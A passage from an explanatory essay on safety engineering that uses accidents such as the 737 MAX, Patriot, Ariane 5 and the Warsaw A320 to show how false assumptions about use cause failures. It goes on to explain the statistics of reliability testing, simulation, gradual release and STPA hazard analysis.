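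On Ethiopian Airlines 302, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right. The captain partly reversed the first nose-down movement and fully reversed the second. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabilizer was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Two brief electric adjustments about half a minute before impact suggest the motor was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer once more and the aeroplane began to dive. All 157 people on board died.

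Four months before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. This remedy was similar to the warning label on the heater and rested on a similar assumption.

A safety assessment has to be based on what pilots will do, even when they should do something else. According to the NTSB, the three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but they include the one that landed safely, so they aren't just a selection of the worst outcomes. Some of the blame could still go to the pilots, since a procedure existed, one crew had found it, and the Ethiopian crew seem to have turned the motor back on.

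The FAA's guidance was partly responsible. In a letter to the agency, the NTSB (2019) raised the safety issue that the guidance did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and had called for better ways to validate assumptions about how people respond to failures.

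Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argue in their report that two crashes of a compliant aeroplane are clear evidence that the regulations are flawed. They also blame production pressure, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the FAA. These explanations are compatible with the NTSB's, because managers under pressure have less reason to question an assumption that keeps a hazard in a lower severity class.

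### Patriot: a few hours or a few days

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. Its designers assumed it would operate in Europe against Soviet targets flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and that each battery would spend only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army put Patriots in permanent positions against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. On 25 February, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for over 100 hours and did not engage the missile.

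The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains why. Once the radar detected a target, the computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only the area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time since the system started, which the clock counted as a whole number of tenths of a second. The computer lost a little precision when it converted this count for the calculation, because its registers held only 24 bits. The auditors' figures imply an error of about 95 billionths of a second for each tenth of a second counted, so the error grew for as long as the system stayed on.

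| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is proportional to the battery's running time and the target's speed. It would be about nine metres for a battery that had been on for four hours and an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour. The software error was therefore also present in the assumed use, but it mattered little there.

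The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses its target when the shift reaches 50%, which by simple proportion takes about 20 hours:

8 × 50 / 20 = 20

Army officials did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a Patriot battery could run before it lost targets. They thought the Israeli case was atypical because they assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They released a software correction on 16 February, and five days later they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. But the officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for detailed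 guidance. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The assumption about running time thus caused harm again when officials worded their warning. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, and their recordings revealed the shift.

The loss of precision was an ordinary software error that a test lasting several days could have exposed, but the Patriot project ran an endurance test only after the failure. Engineers expected a battery to move every few hours, so they had little reason to leave one running for four days. The General Accounting Office claims that the Patriot could not track this Scud without an accurate clock, but not that it would have hit the missile with one.

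### Ariane 5: the same software on a different path

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. It had two inertial reference systems, one of them a backup, to measure its attitude and motion. The systems and their software were almost the same as those on the older Ariane 4.

Part of this software aligned the unit before lift-off and had no use afterwards. On Ariane 4 it still ran for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it at the last moment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) presumes that the engineers were reluctant to change software that worked well.

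The alignment program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed safely below this limit on Ariane 4's path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later because it was running an identical program. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

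The engineers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four, but left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but not on Ariane 5's flight path.

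Simulations of the whole flight could still have revealed the problem. The project first planned to include the real units, but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models. Its engineers argued that the units were already fully qualified and that the test signals would not be precise enough. The board accepted the technical arguments, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had validated the units for the new rocket. Boeing made a similar substitution when it moved the simulated stabilizer directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor. In both projects, the simulations relied on the engineers' assumptions about how the source of the trouble would behave.

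Even the shutdown followed the specification, which required the unit to stop its processor after any software exception. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup can handle because it is unlikely to develop the same fault at the same moment. The unprotected conversion was a design error, and the board considered the project's failure to catch it in review a contributory factor. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes the tests as "not sufficiently representative" and promises tests that run real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

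### Warsaw: how a computer recognises a landing

After landing, an airliner slows down using its wheel brakes, thrust reversers (which direct engine thrust forwards) and ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift). Spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in the air, so the Airbus A320's computers allowed them to operate only after detecting a landing. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on the shock absorbers of each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both gears. The reversers needed the load on both gears. This logic rested on the assumption that an aeroplane would produce these signals promptly after landing.

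On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and added about 20 knots to their speed as their manual recommended. They were banking slightly to the right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres from the start of the runway. The left gear took another nine seconds and 755 metres to compress far enough to register. The spoilers and reversers began to operate only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later. The aeroplane ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died.

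The recorded sequence matches the computers' logic, so they seem to have worked as designed. The extra speed protected the aeroplane from wind shear, but it also kept some of the weight on the wings and delayed the signal from the left landing gear. The wheels aquaplaned, or slid on a film of water, probably from the start of the landing roll. Three of the four main tyres were considerably worn, which may have made the aquaplaning worse.

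The crew also made mistakes. Their instruments showed a tailwind above the aeroplane's limit, but they did not act on it or consider whether the runway was long enough for their higher speed. They tried to brake when they should have taken off again for another attempt. The control tower had reported a wind partly from ahead, but the flight recorder showed an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown. Making the landing logic depend on a normal touchdown was still a poor choice, because crews most need the brakes in a long, fast landing on a wet runway, though Airbus could fairly object that this landing was outside the conditions it had approved.

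### Do aircraft accidents ever come from failed verification?

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that all of them have come from a failure to validate requirements. They often trace this failure to mistakes in describing the environment or analysing hazards, or to problems in the organisations involved. Their main example is the 737 MAX. They don't cite a survey of accidents, and their claim is too broad if taken literally, since worn parts and pilots' mistakes also cause crashes. It is more plausible if limited to design faults in aircraft systems.

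Even the 737 MAX may not perfectly fit the pattern of a verified system failing because use differed from what was assumed. The House committee's report has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". If that is right, verification should have caught that failure too, although meeting the requirements would not have corrected the assumption about pilots.

Qantas flight 72 is harder to classify. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to produce false spikes in its readings. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aeroplane down, which injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

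The computers' algorithm generally coped well with bad data but could not handle several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, according to the investigation, as quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. The ATSB's notice (2011) calls the problem a design limitation and reports that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it.

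Bloomfield and Rushby count checking a system against its safety requirements as verification, so whether verification failed here depends, as with the Therac-25, on how broad those requirements were. If Airbus required that one faulty unit must never cause a dive, verification failed to reveal a violation. If the requirement covered only the patterns of bad data that the engineers had foreseen, the requirement was incomplete.

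Malaysia Airlines flight 124 looks more like an ordinary software error. In August 2005, the Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth because software in its air data unit was using data from an accelerometer the unit had already identified as faulty. It is hard to imagine the designers intended this. But the crew regained control and landed without injuries, so the flight was not an accident and doesn't contradict the claim. Counting only accidents leaves out verification failures that a crew or a backup contained.

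Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that verification removes so many programming errors that most of the remaining dangers are false assumptions. Suppose a set of aircraft designs starts with 1,000 programming errors and 20 false assumptions, any of which could eventually cause a crash. Verification removes 999 of the errors, and validation removes 15 of the assumptions. Five of the six remaining dangers are false assumptions, even though programming errors originally outnumbered them fifty to one. If verification had removed the last error too, every remaining crash would come from a false assumption, however good or bad the validation was.

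Bloomfield and Rushby's claim, if roughly right, is therefore good evidence that verification works in aviation. They credit fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but familiar to the industry. The claim alone does not show that aviation is bad at validation. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, a rate that would be impossible if most requirements were wrong. But the claim does suggest that further work on validation would help more than further work on verification. In the invented example, more validation could remove five dangers, and more verification at most one.

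The proportions could be quite different where verification is weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby think machine-learning systems are difficult to verify because engineers do not know in detail how such a system works in any particular case. Such a system could have many undiscovered errors as well as false assumptions about its use.

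## How much testing would show that a system is safe in actual use?

Even if the heater's cut-off switch worked in all two hundred of the engineers' tip-over tests, they wouldn't know that it always works. A switch that fails once in a thousand falls would pass all two hundred tests about 82% of the time. But the engineers can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

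Let p be the probability that the switch fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This result, called the rule of three, gives 3/200 for 200 tip-overs, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%, or about one failure in 67 tip-overs. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of runs of 200 tip-overs would finish without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this switch is good, because that probability would also depend on what the engineers knew about the switch beforehand.

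For 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, and for 50% confidence it is 0.7. One failure during the test raises the numerator for 95% confidence to about 4.7.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A count of zero is useful only if someone would have noticed a failure, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A tip-over test would also record no failures if nobody checked that the current had stopped.

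### A billion hours without a failure

The rule also works for hours of operation. If a system runs for t hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/t per hour. Airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

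Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different method. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. This observer should put the probability of a further t hours without failure at:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so the observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure to have even a 50% chance of another billion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a billion hours is about 115,000 years, or over a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

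Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. To limit the chance of rejecting a system that meets the target to 5%, and the chance of accepting one that is ten times worse to 1%, they would need to wait for three failures, which would take about 342 years.

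These targets are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, if a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing is more practical for a system that rarely has to act, because it needs fewer trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per trial, testing to their target would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but about 16 months for one that receives one input a day. Flight controls need at least ten inputs a second, so they would not benefit, but the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor could. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under UK nuclear guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By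 the rule of three, engineers could support that figure with 30,000 simulated emergencies if none of them caused a failure. Ashmore (2014) also argues, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

A system that fails once in 10,000 demands and a backup that fails once in 100,000 would together fail once in a billion demands only if their failures were independent. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, combining programs written by separate teams improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the other. Butler and Finelli add that it would take over 100 million hours of testing to rule out shared failures that are rare but still frequent enough to matter.

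### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need this many miles without a death:

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one person died during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

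Other claims need much more driving. The developer has to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and has to distinguish two similar rates to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
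| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Developers can measure crash rates much sooner than death rates, but inferring the death rate from the crash rate assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers. A car that never scrapes a bollard but sometimes fails to see a lorry across a motorway would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

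The human benchmark is also uncertain. The 2013 figure includes motorcycles, which had about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, and the overall rate was 1.73 in 1994. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark. For example, they could compare driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. He adds that a good overall rate can hide concentrated risks, such as risk transferred from one group to another.

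### Tests with the wrong mix of situations

These calculations all assume that each kind of situation occurs as often in the trials as it does in actual use. These frequencies are called the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini note that a product's reliability is always specific to a particular environment.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 common situations and once in 50 rare ones. The testers believe that rare situations make up 0.1% of use, so they make them 0.1% of the tests. The failure rate they should expect to measure is:

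0.999 × 1/10,000 + 0.001 × 1/50 ≈ 1.2 in 10,000

But rare situations actually make up 2% of use, so the true rate is:

0.98 × 1/10,000 + 0.02 × 1/50 ≈ 5.0 in 10,000

The system fails about four times as often in use as in testing, although nothing about the system has changed. Rare situations cause about 17% of the failures in the tests and 80% of those in use. Running more tests from the same mix does not help:

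| Number of tests | Expected failures | Typical 95% interval for the rate, per 10,000 | True rate in use, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 120 | 0.98 to 1.41 | 5.0 |
| 100 million | 11,990 | 1.18 to 1.22 | 5.0 |

The larger test gives a more precise estimate of a figure that doesn't describe actual use. Its narrow interval could also make people more confident in that figure.

A clean test record has the same problem. Suppose another system passes 30,000 tests with the same mix. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one failure in 10,000. But only 30 of those tests covered rare situations, and for these the bound is 3/30, or 10%. If 2% of actual use consists of rare situations, they alone could cause 20 failures in 10,000 uses. If no test covers a situation, such as laundry on the heater, the test record puts no limit on how often the system fails there.

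If the mix of situations in testing differs from the mix in actual use, testers who recorded the type of each situation can partly correct for the difference. They multiply the failure rate for each type by its share of actual use, then add the results. This requires them to have thought of each type, tested it often enough and measured how common it is. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought it was not yet possible to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. However, they cited industrial work in which predictions from representative tests proved accurate once the software was in use.

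Even a correct average failure rate can mislead an individual user. In the example, a customer who meets only rare situations sees a failure once in 50 uses, about 40 times the average rate. The Patriot battery at Dhahran was similarly far from average use because it had been running for an unusually long time.

### Why the remaining faults are mostly rare ones

Developers usually fix the faults they find, so testing removes the faults that show up often and leaves the ones that rarely do. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first bug fix, 0.11 after the second and 0.0026 after the third. The next three fixes only brought it down to 0.0008.

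One very rare fault may not matter much, but a large system can have many. Suppose 1,000 different situations each make the system fail, and each arises once in a million uses. Together they cause one failure in 1,000 uses. Ten thousand representative tests would almost certainly reveal a fault that appears once in 100 uses, but they would probably reveal only about ten of these rare faults, and fixing those ten would reduce the failure rate by only 1%. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

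Further testing therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### When the software or its surroundings change

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that high confidence in a fix seems to require running the program for a long time again. In some large systems, further fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

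Koopman applies this to driverless cars, whose software may be updated weekly, and each update could invalidate earlier experience. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive 420,000 miles in a week. If experience with earlier versions didn't count, a week without a death would give an upper bound of about 710 deaths per 100 million miles, about 650 times the rate for human drivers.

Discarding the old miles is too strict if the update only changes a dashboard icon. But to keep them as evidence, the developer has to show that the change cannot affect how the car drives. This is easier if the safety-critical functions run separately from the rest of the software. It is hard for a learned component, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations the developer did not mean to change.

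Koopman says that changes in the surroundings can also invalidate earlier experience. Ariane 5 reused software that had a good record on Ariane 4, but its flight path was different, so that record no longer applied. Engineers call this kind of problem distribution shift when it affects learned components.

### What simulation can add

A developer might try to simulate billions of miles because simulation costs little, but every simulator has environment assumptions built into it. If a programmer assumes that a lift coasts 8 inches, a billion simulated rides will all stop a quarter of an inch below the floor, and the developer won't learn from them that a worn lift coasts 10 inches.

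Suppose the simulated scenarios follow the operational profile. Let d be the fraction of actual use in which the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality. Then:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Even if the simulated failure rate is practically zero after a billion runs, the real rate could be as high as d. Engineers could show with 95% confidence that d is below one in 10,000 by comparing about 30,000 real trials with their simulations and finding no such disagreement. But if the system passed all the simulations, it must also have passed all 30,000 real trials, and those trials alone would show with the same confidence that the real failure rate is below one in 10,000.

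Simulation adds more when engineers validate it with measurements instead of passes and failures. They can measure a car's braking distance at several speeds on wet and dry roads, check the simulator against the results, and then use it for speeds in between. This assumes that braking distance changes smoothly between the measured points and that the simulator includes everything that affects it. A simulation can easily omit something important, as Boeing's 737 MAX trial did when it left out the alarms.

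Simulation also helps engineers find failures. A simulated crash that they can reproduce on a test track is a real problem, however crude the simulator. In Stanford's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025), the aerospace engineer Mykel Kochenderfer explains that developers often run huge numbers of simulations before they find a single failure. His laboratory uses AI models to guide the search. He warns that an unrealistic simulator can make a system look much safer or much more dangerous than it is, and says the mix of scenarios should match the real world as closely as possible. Even then, he sees no hard guarantee that the simulator covers everything.

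### Testing dangerous situations more often

Testers can use importance sampling to avoid waiting for rare situations to come up by chance. They test dangerous situations more often than these occur in use, then give each resulting failure less weight to compensate.

In the earlier example, they could run 10,000 common situations and 10,000 rare ones, and would expect one failure in the common situations and 200 in the rare ones. Each failure's weight is the situation's share of use divided by its share of the tests, which gives 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for common situations and 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for rare ones. The estimated failure rate is:

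(1 × 1.96 + 200 × 0.04) / 20,000 ≈ 5.0 in 10,000

This is the true rate, and the 200 failures also help the engineers find the cause. But the weights depend on the assumed profile. If the testers still believe that rare situations make up 0.1% of use, the weights become 1.998 and 0.002, and the estimate falls back to 1.2 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed but does not provide the profile. It also misses any failure in situations that the testers never sample.

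Stress testing subjects a system to harsher conditions than it should ever meet, on the assumption that a system that passes a harder test would also pass an easier one. A bridge that holds twice its expected load, for example, will almost certainly hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini say that this assumption is usually false for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some identifiable stress. They regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs.

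The earlier accidents support both sides. Longer test runs would have exposed the Patriot's clock error, and tests at a higher horizontal velocity would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5's software. But harsher tests of the Qantas A330's computers, with more frequent spikes, could have missed the fault that made the aircraft dive when spikes came 1.2 seconds apart.

### Prior confidence and gradual release

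Airliners enter service without a billion hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers also rely on their understanding of the design, on reviews and on analysis. If this work gives them 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n hours without failure are likely. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference because it makes worst-case assumptions about the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

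Suppose that if there is a fault, it causes failures at a constant rate λ per hour. After n hours without failure, the probability of another 10n is:

(0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−11λn)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λn))

The engineers don't know λ, so they use the value that makes this probability lowest. At that value, λn is about a quarter and the probability is about 96%. With only 50% prior confidence that there are no faults, it would be about 60%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knows nothing about the system beforehand, would put it at about 9%.

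Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior confidence. The 95% already guaranteed at least a 95% chance of no failure, and the test raised that by about one percentage point. Whether the engineers' 95% is justified matters far more than whether they test for another month.

A good track record only weakly supports so much confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% would take 18 successes in a row. Each of those products would have to meet the same extreme reliability target, and confirming that takes years of operation.

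The confidence also has to cover the assumptions about the environment. If engineers are 95% sure that the code meets its specification but have not checked how pilots respond to a fault, they cannot use 95% in the formula.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine prior confidence with a gradual release, which they call bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so the manufacturer might need assurance for 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. Each year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the next. In the Stanford interview, Kochenderfer describes a similar approach at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which drove many miles in places such as San Francisco before expanding elsewhere. This reasoning depends on next year's use resembling last year's. A year of driving on dry streets is weak evidence that a car will be safe in a city with snow. Gradual release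 also makes the first passengers part of the test.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that systems with learned components qualify for this method, because those components are so hard to verify. Without strong prior confidence, a failure-free record is much weaker evidence of future safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that finishes its first year without a failure and drives twice as many miles in its second has only a one in three chance of finishing the second year without a failure.

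## How can assumptions about use be checked before release?

Engineers can be confident in a system before release only if they have checked their assumptions about its use as well as its code. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car hire company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The area depends on car ferries, and the device disabled hire cars during crossings because they were moving with their engines off. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, but its designers had wrongly assumed that any car moving with its engine off was being stolen. They could have discovered this mistake by observing a few customers for a week.

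### Watching how people work

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as procedures and designers describe it, from work as done, the job as people carry it out. Suppose engineers are designing new doors for a commuter train. Under the rule book, the guard must look along the whole platform and then press a button to close the doors. An engineer rides with the guards for two weeks, including late evenings, and notes each time they depart from the rule book. When the train is late, some guards press the button before they look, because the old doors close slowly enough for passengers to jump clear. Engineers who relied on the rule book alone would have assumed that somebody always looks before the doors move.

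The engineer also has to ask why the guards do this. Asking guards what happened on the last late train is better than asking whether they follow the rules, since most people will say they do.

Observation can easily miss rare habits. If guards skip the check on one departure in 100, an observer who watches 50 departures has a 61% chance of never seeing a skipped check (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Guards may also be more careful when an engineer is watching. And their current habits developed around the old doors, so they may change once faster doors are installed.

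Products for the public are harder to study because their users have no rule book or common training. Bloomfield and Rushby note that guidance on human factors typically focuses on trained operators, but engineers also need to consider how very different people adapt to a system and find imaginative uses for it.

### Hazard analysis that includes people

Two older methods of hazard analysis focus on things that break. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the ways each component can fail. Neither is well suited to the hire cars, because no part of the cars failed.

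Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a computer or a person, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. A command that makes sense according to the model can be dangerous if the model is wrong.

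Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides STPA into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could occur. He includes flawed assumptions and human confusion among the causes STPA can help anticipate.

*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a train door controller that can open or close a door, or stop either movement. Sensors report the door's position and anything blocking it. Other inputs report whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. The process model contains the controller's current estimate of each of these, which can be "unknown".

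Suppose the hazards are an open door on a moving train and a closed door when passengers have to escape. The analysts then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For "open door", they might write:

| What happens to the command | When this is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The train has stopped and passengers need to evacuate |
| The controller gives it | The train is moving |
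| The controller gives it too early or too late | The train is still rolling into the station, or smoke has already filled the carriage |
| The controller ends it too soon or continues it too long | The door stops half open during an evacuation |

In the last step, the analysts ask how each of these could happen. For example, the controller might fail to open the door in an evacuation because it registers no emergency until someone switches on the emergency indicator. If only the driver can switch on the indicator, the driver might not know about smoke in the last carriage, or might think it is safer to reach the next station first. All the equipment is working in this case. The analysis has revealed an environment assumption that the driver learns of every emergency and reports it promptly. The engineers can now test that assumption, or give passengers an emergency handle so that safety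 no longer depends on it.

People can have false process models too. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, touching down so softly that its weight did not activate its wheel switches. The thrust reversers therefore stayed shut, as they had for a time at Warsaw in 1993. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aeroplane forwards. It eventually hit an embankment.

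Leveson and Thomas say that in all the comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They also say that in some cases, analysts studied a system without being told about an accident it had been in, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the accident shows that the scenario the other methods missed was real. But Leveson created STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for only some of the comparisons.

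Independent results are more modest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than the other two, but it took these inexperienced analysts longer, which does not fit the claim about cost. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

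The number of requirements is also an imperfect measure, because a long list can contain many trivial items and omit the one that matters. The experiment also did not follow any of the systems into service. Teikari reviewed four methods for nuclear control systems and reports that STPA found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. Clark (2019) cites research for the US electricity industry concluding that no single method can deal with the complexities of digital hazards. Sandia National Laboratories responded by building a process on both STPA and fault trees, which seems sensible because equipment still breaks.

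### Trials with representative users

STPA can show that safety depends on a driver's response, but the engineers still have to find out how drivers respond. They could test 30 of the railway's drivers in a simulator, including recent recruits and people at the end of a night shift. Each driver would be dealing with a signal fault and running late when smoke began to spread in the last carriage. The driver would learn of the smoke only as they would on a real train, perhaps through a confused call from a passenger.

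A simulator trial should reproduce the cause of a problem and let its effects follow, which Boeing's 737 MAX trial did not do. Even small omissions from a simulator can change what people do. Leveson and Thomas describe a certified flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although they were the same parts as in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots kept braking for longer and harder than they needed to. The engineers could have trained the pilots or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to add the missing movement. Any measurements of how hard pilots brake taken in this simulator would have been wrong, even though the pilots and pedals were real.

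A trial can disprove an assumption with far fewer drivers than it needs to confirm one. If six of the 30 drivers fail to report the smoke, the engineers know they cannot rely on drivers to do so. If all 30 report it, the failure rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Reducing that bound to 1% would take 300 drivers. Testing 30 drivers ten times each would not be equivalent, because they would soon learn to expect smoke.

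Engineers should also write down what they expect people to do before they watch them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared predictions from methods for estimating human error with the performance of operating crews on a nuclear plant simulator. Such comparisons test how well analysts predict behaviour in the scenarios they are given, but not whether they would have thought of those scenarios themselves.

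### Known and unknown scenarios

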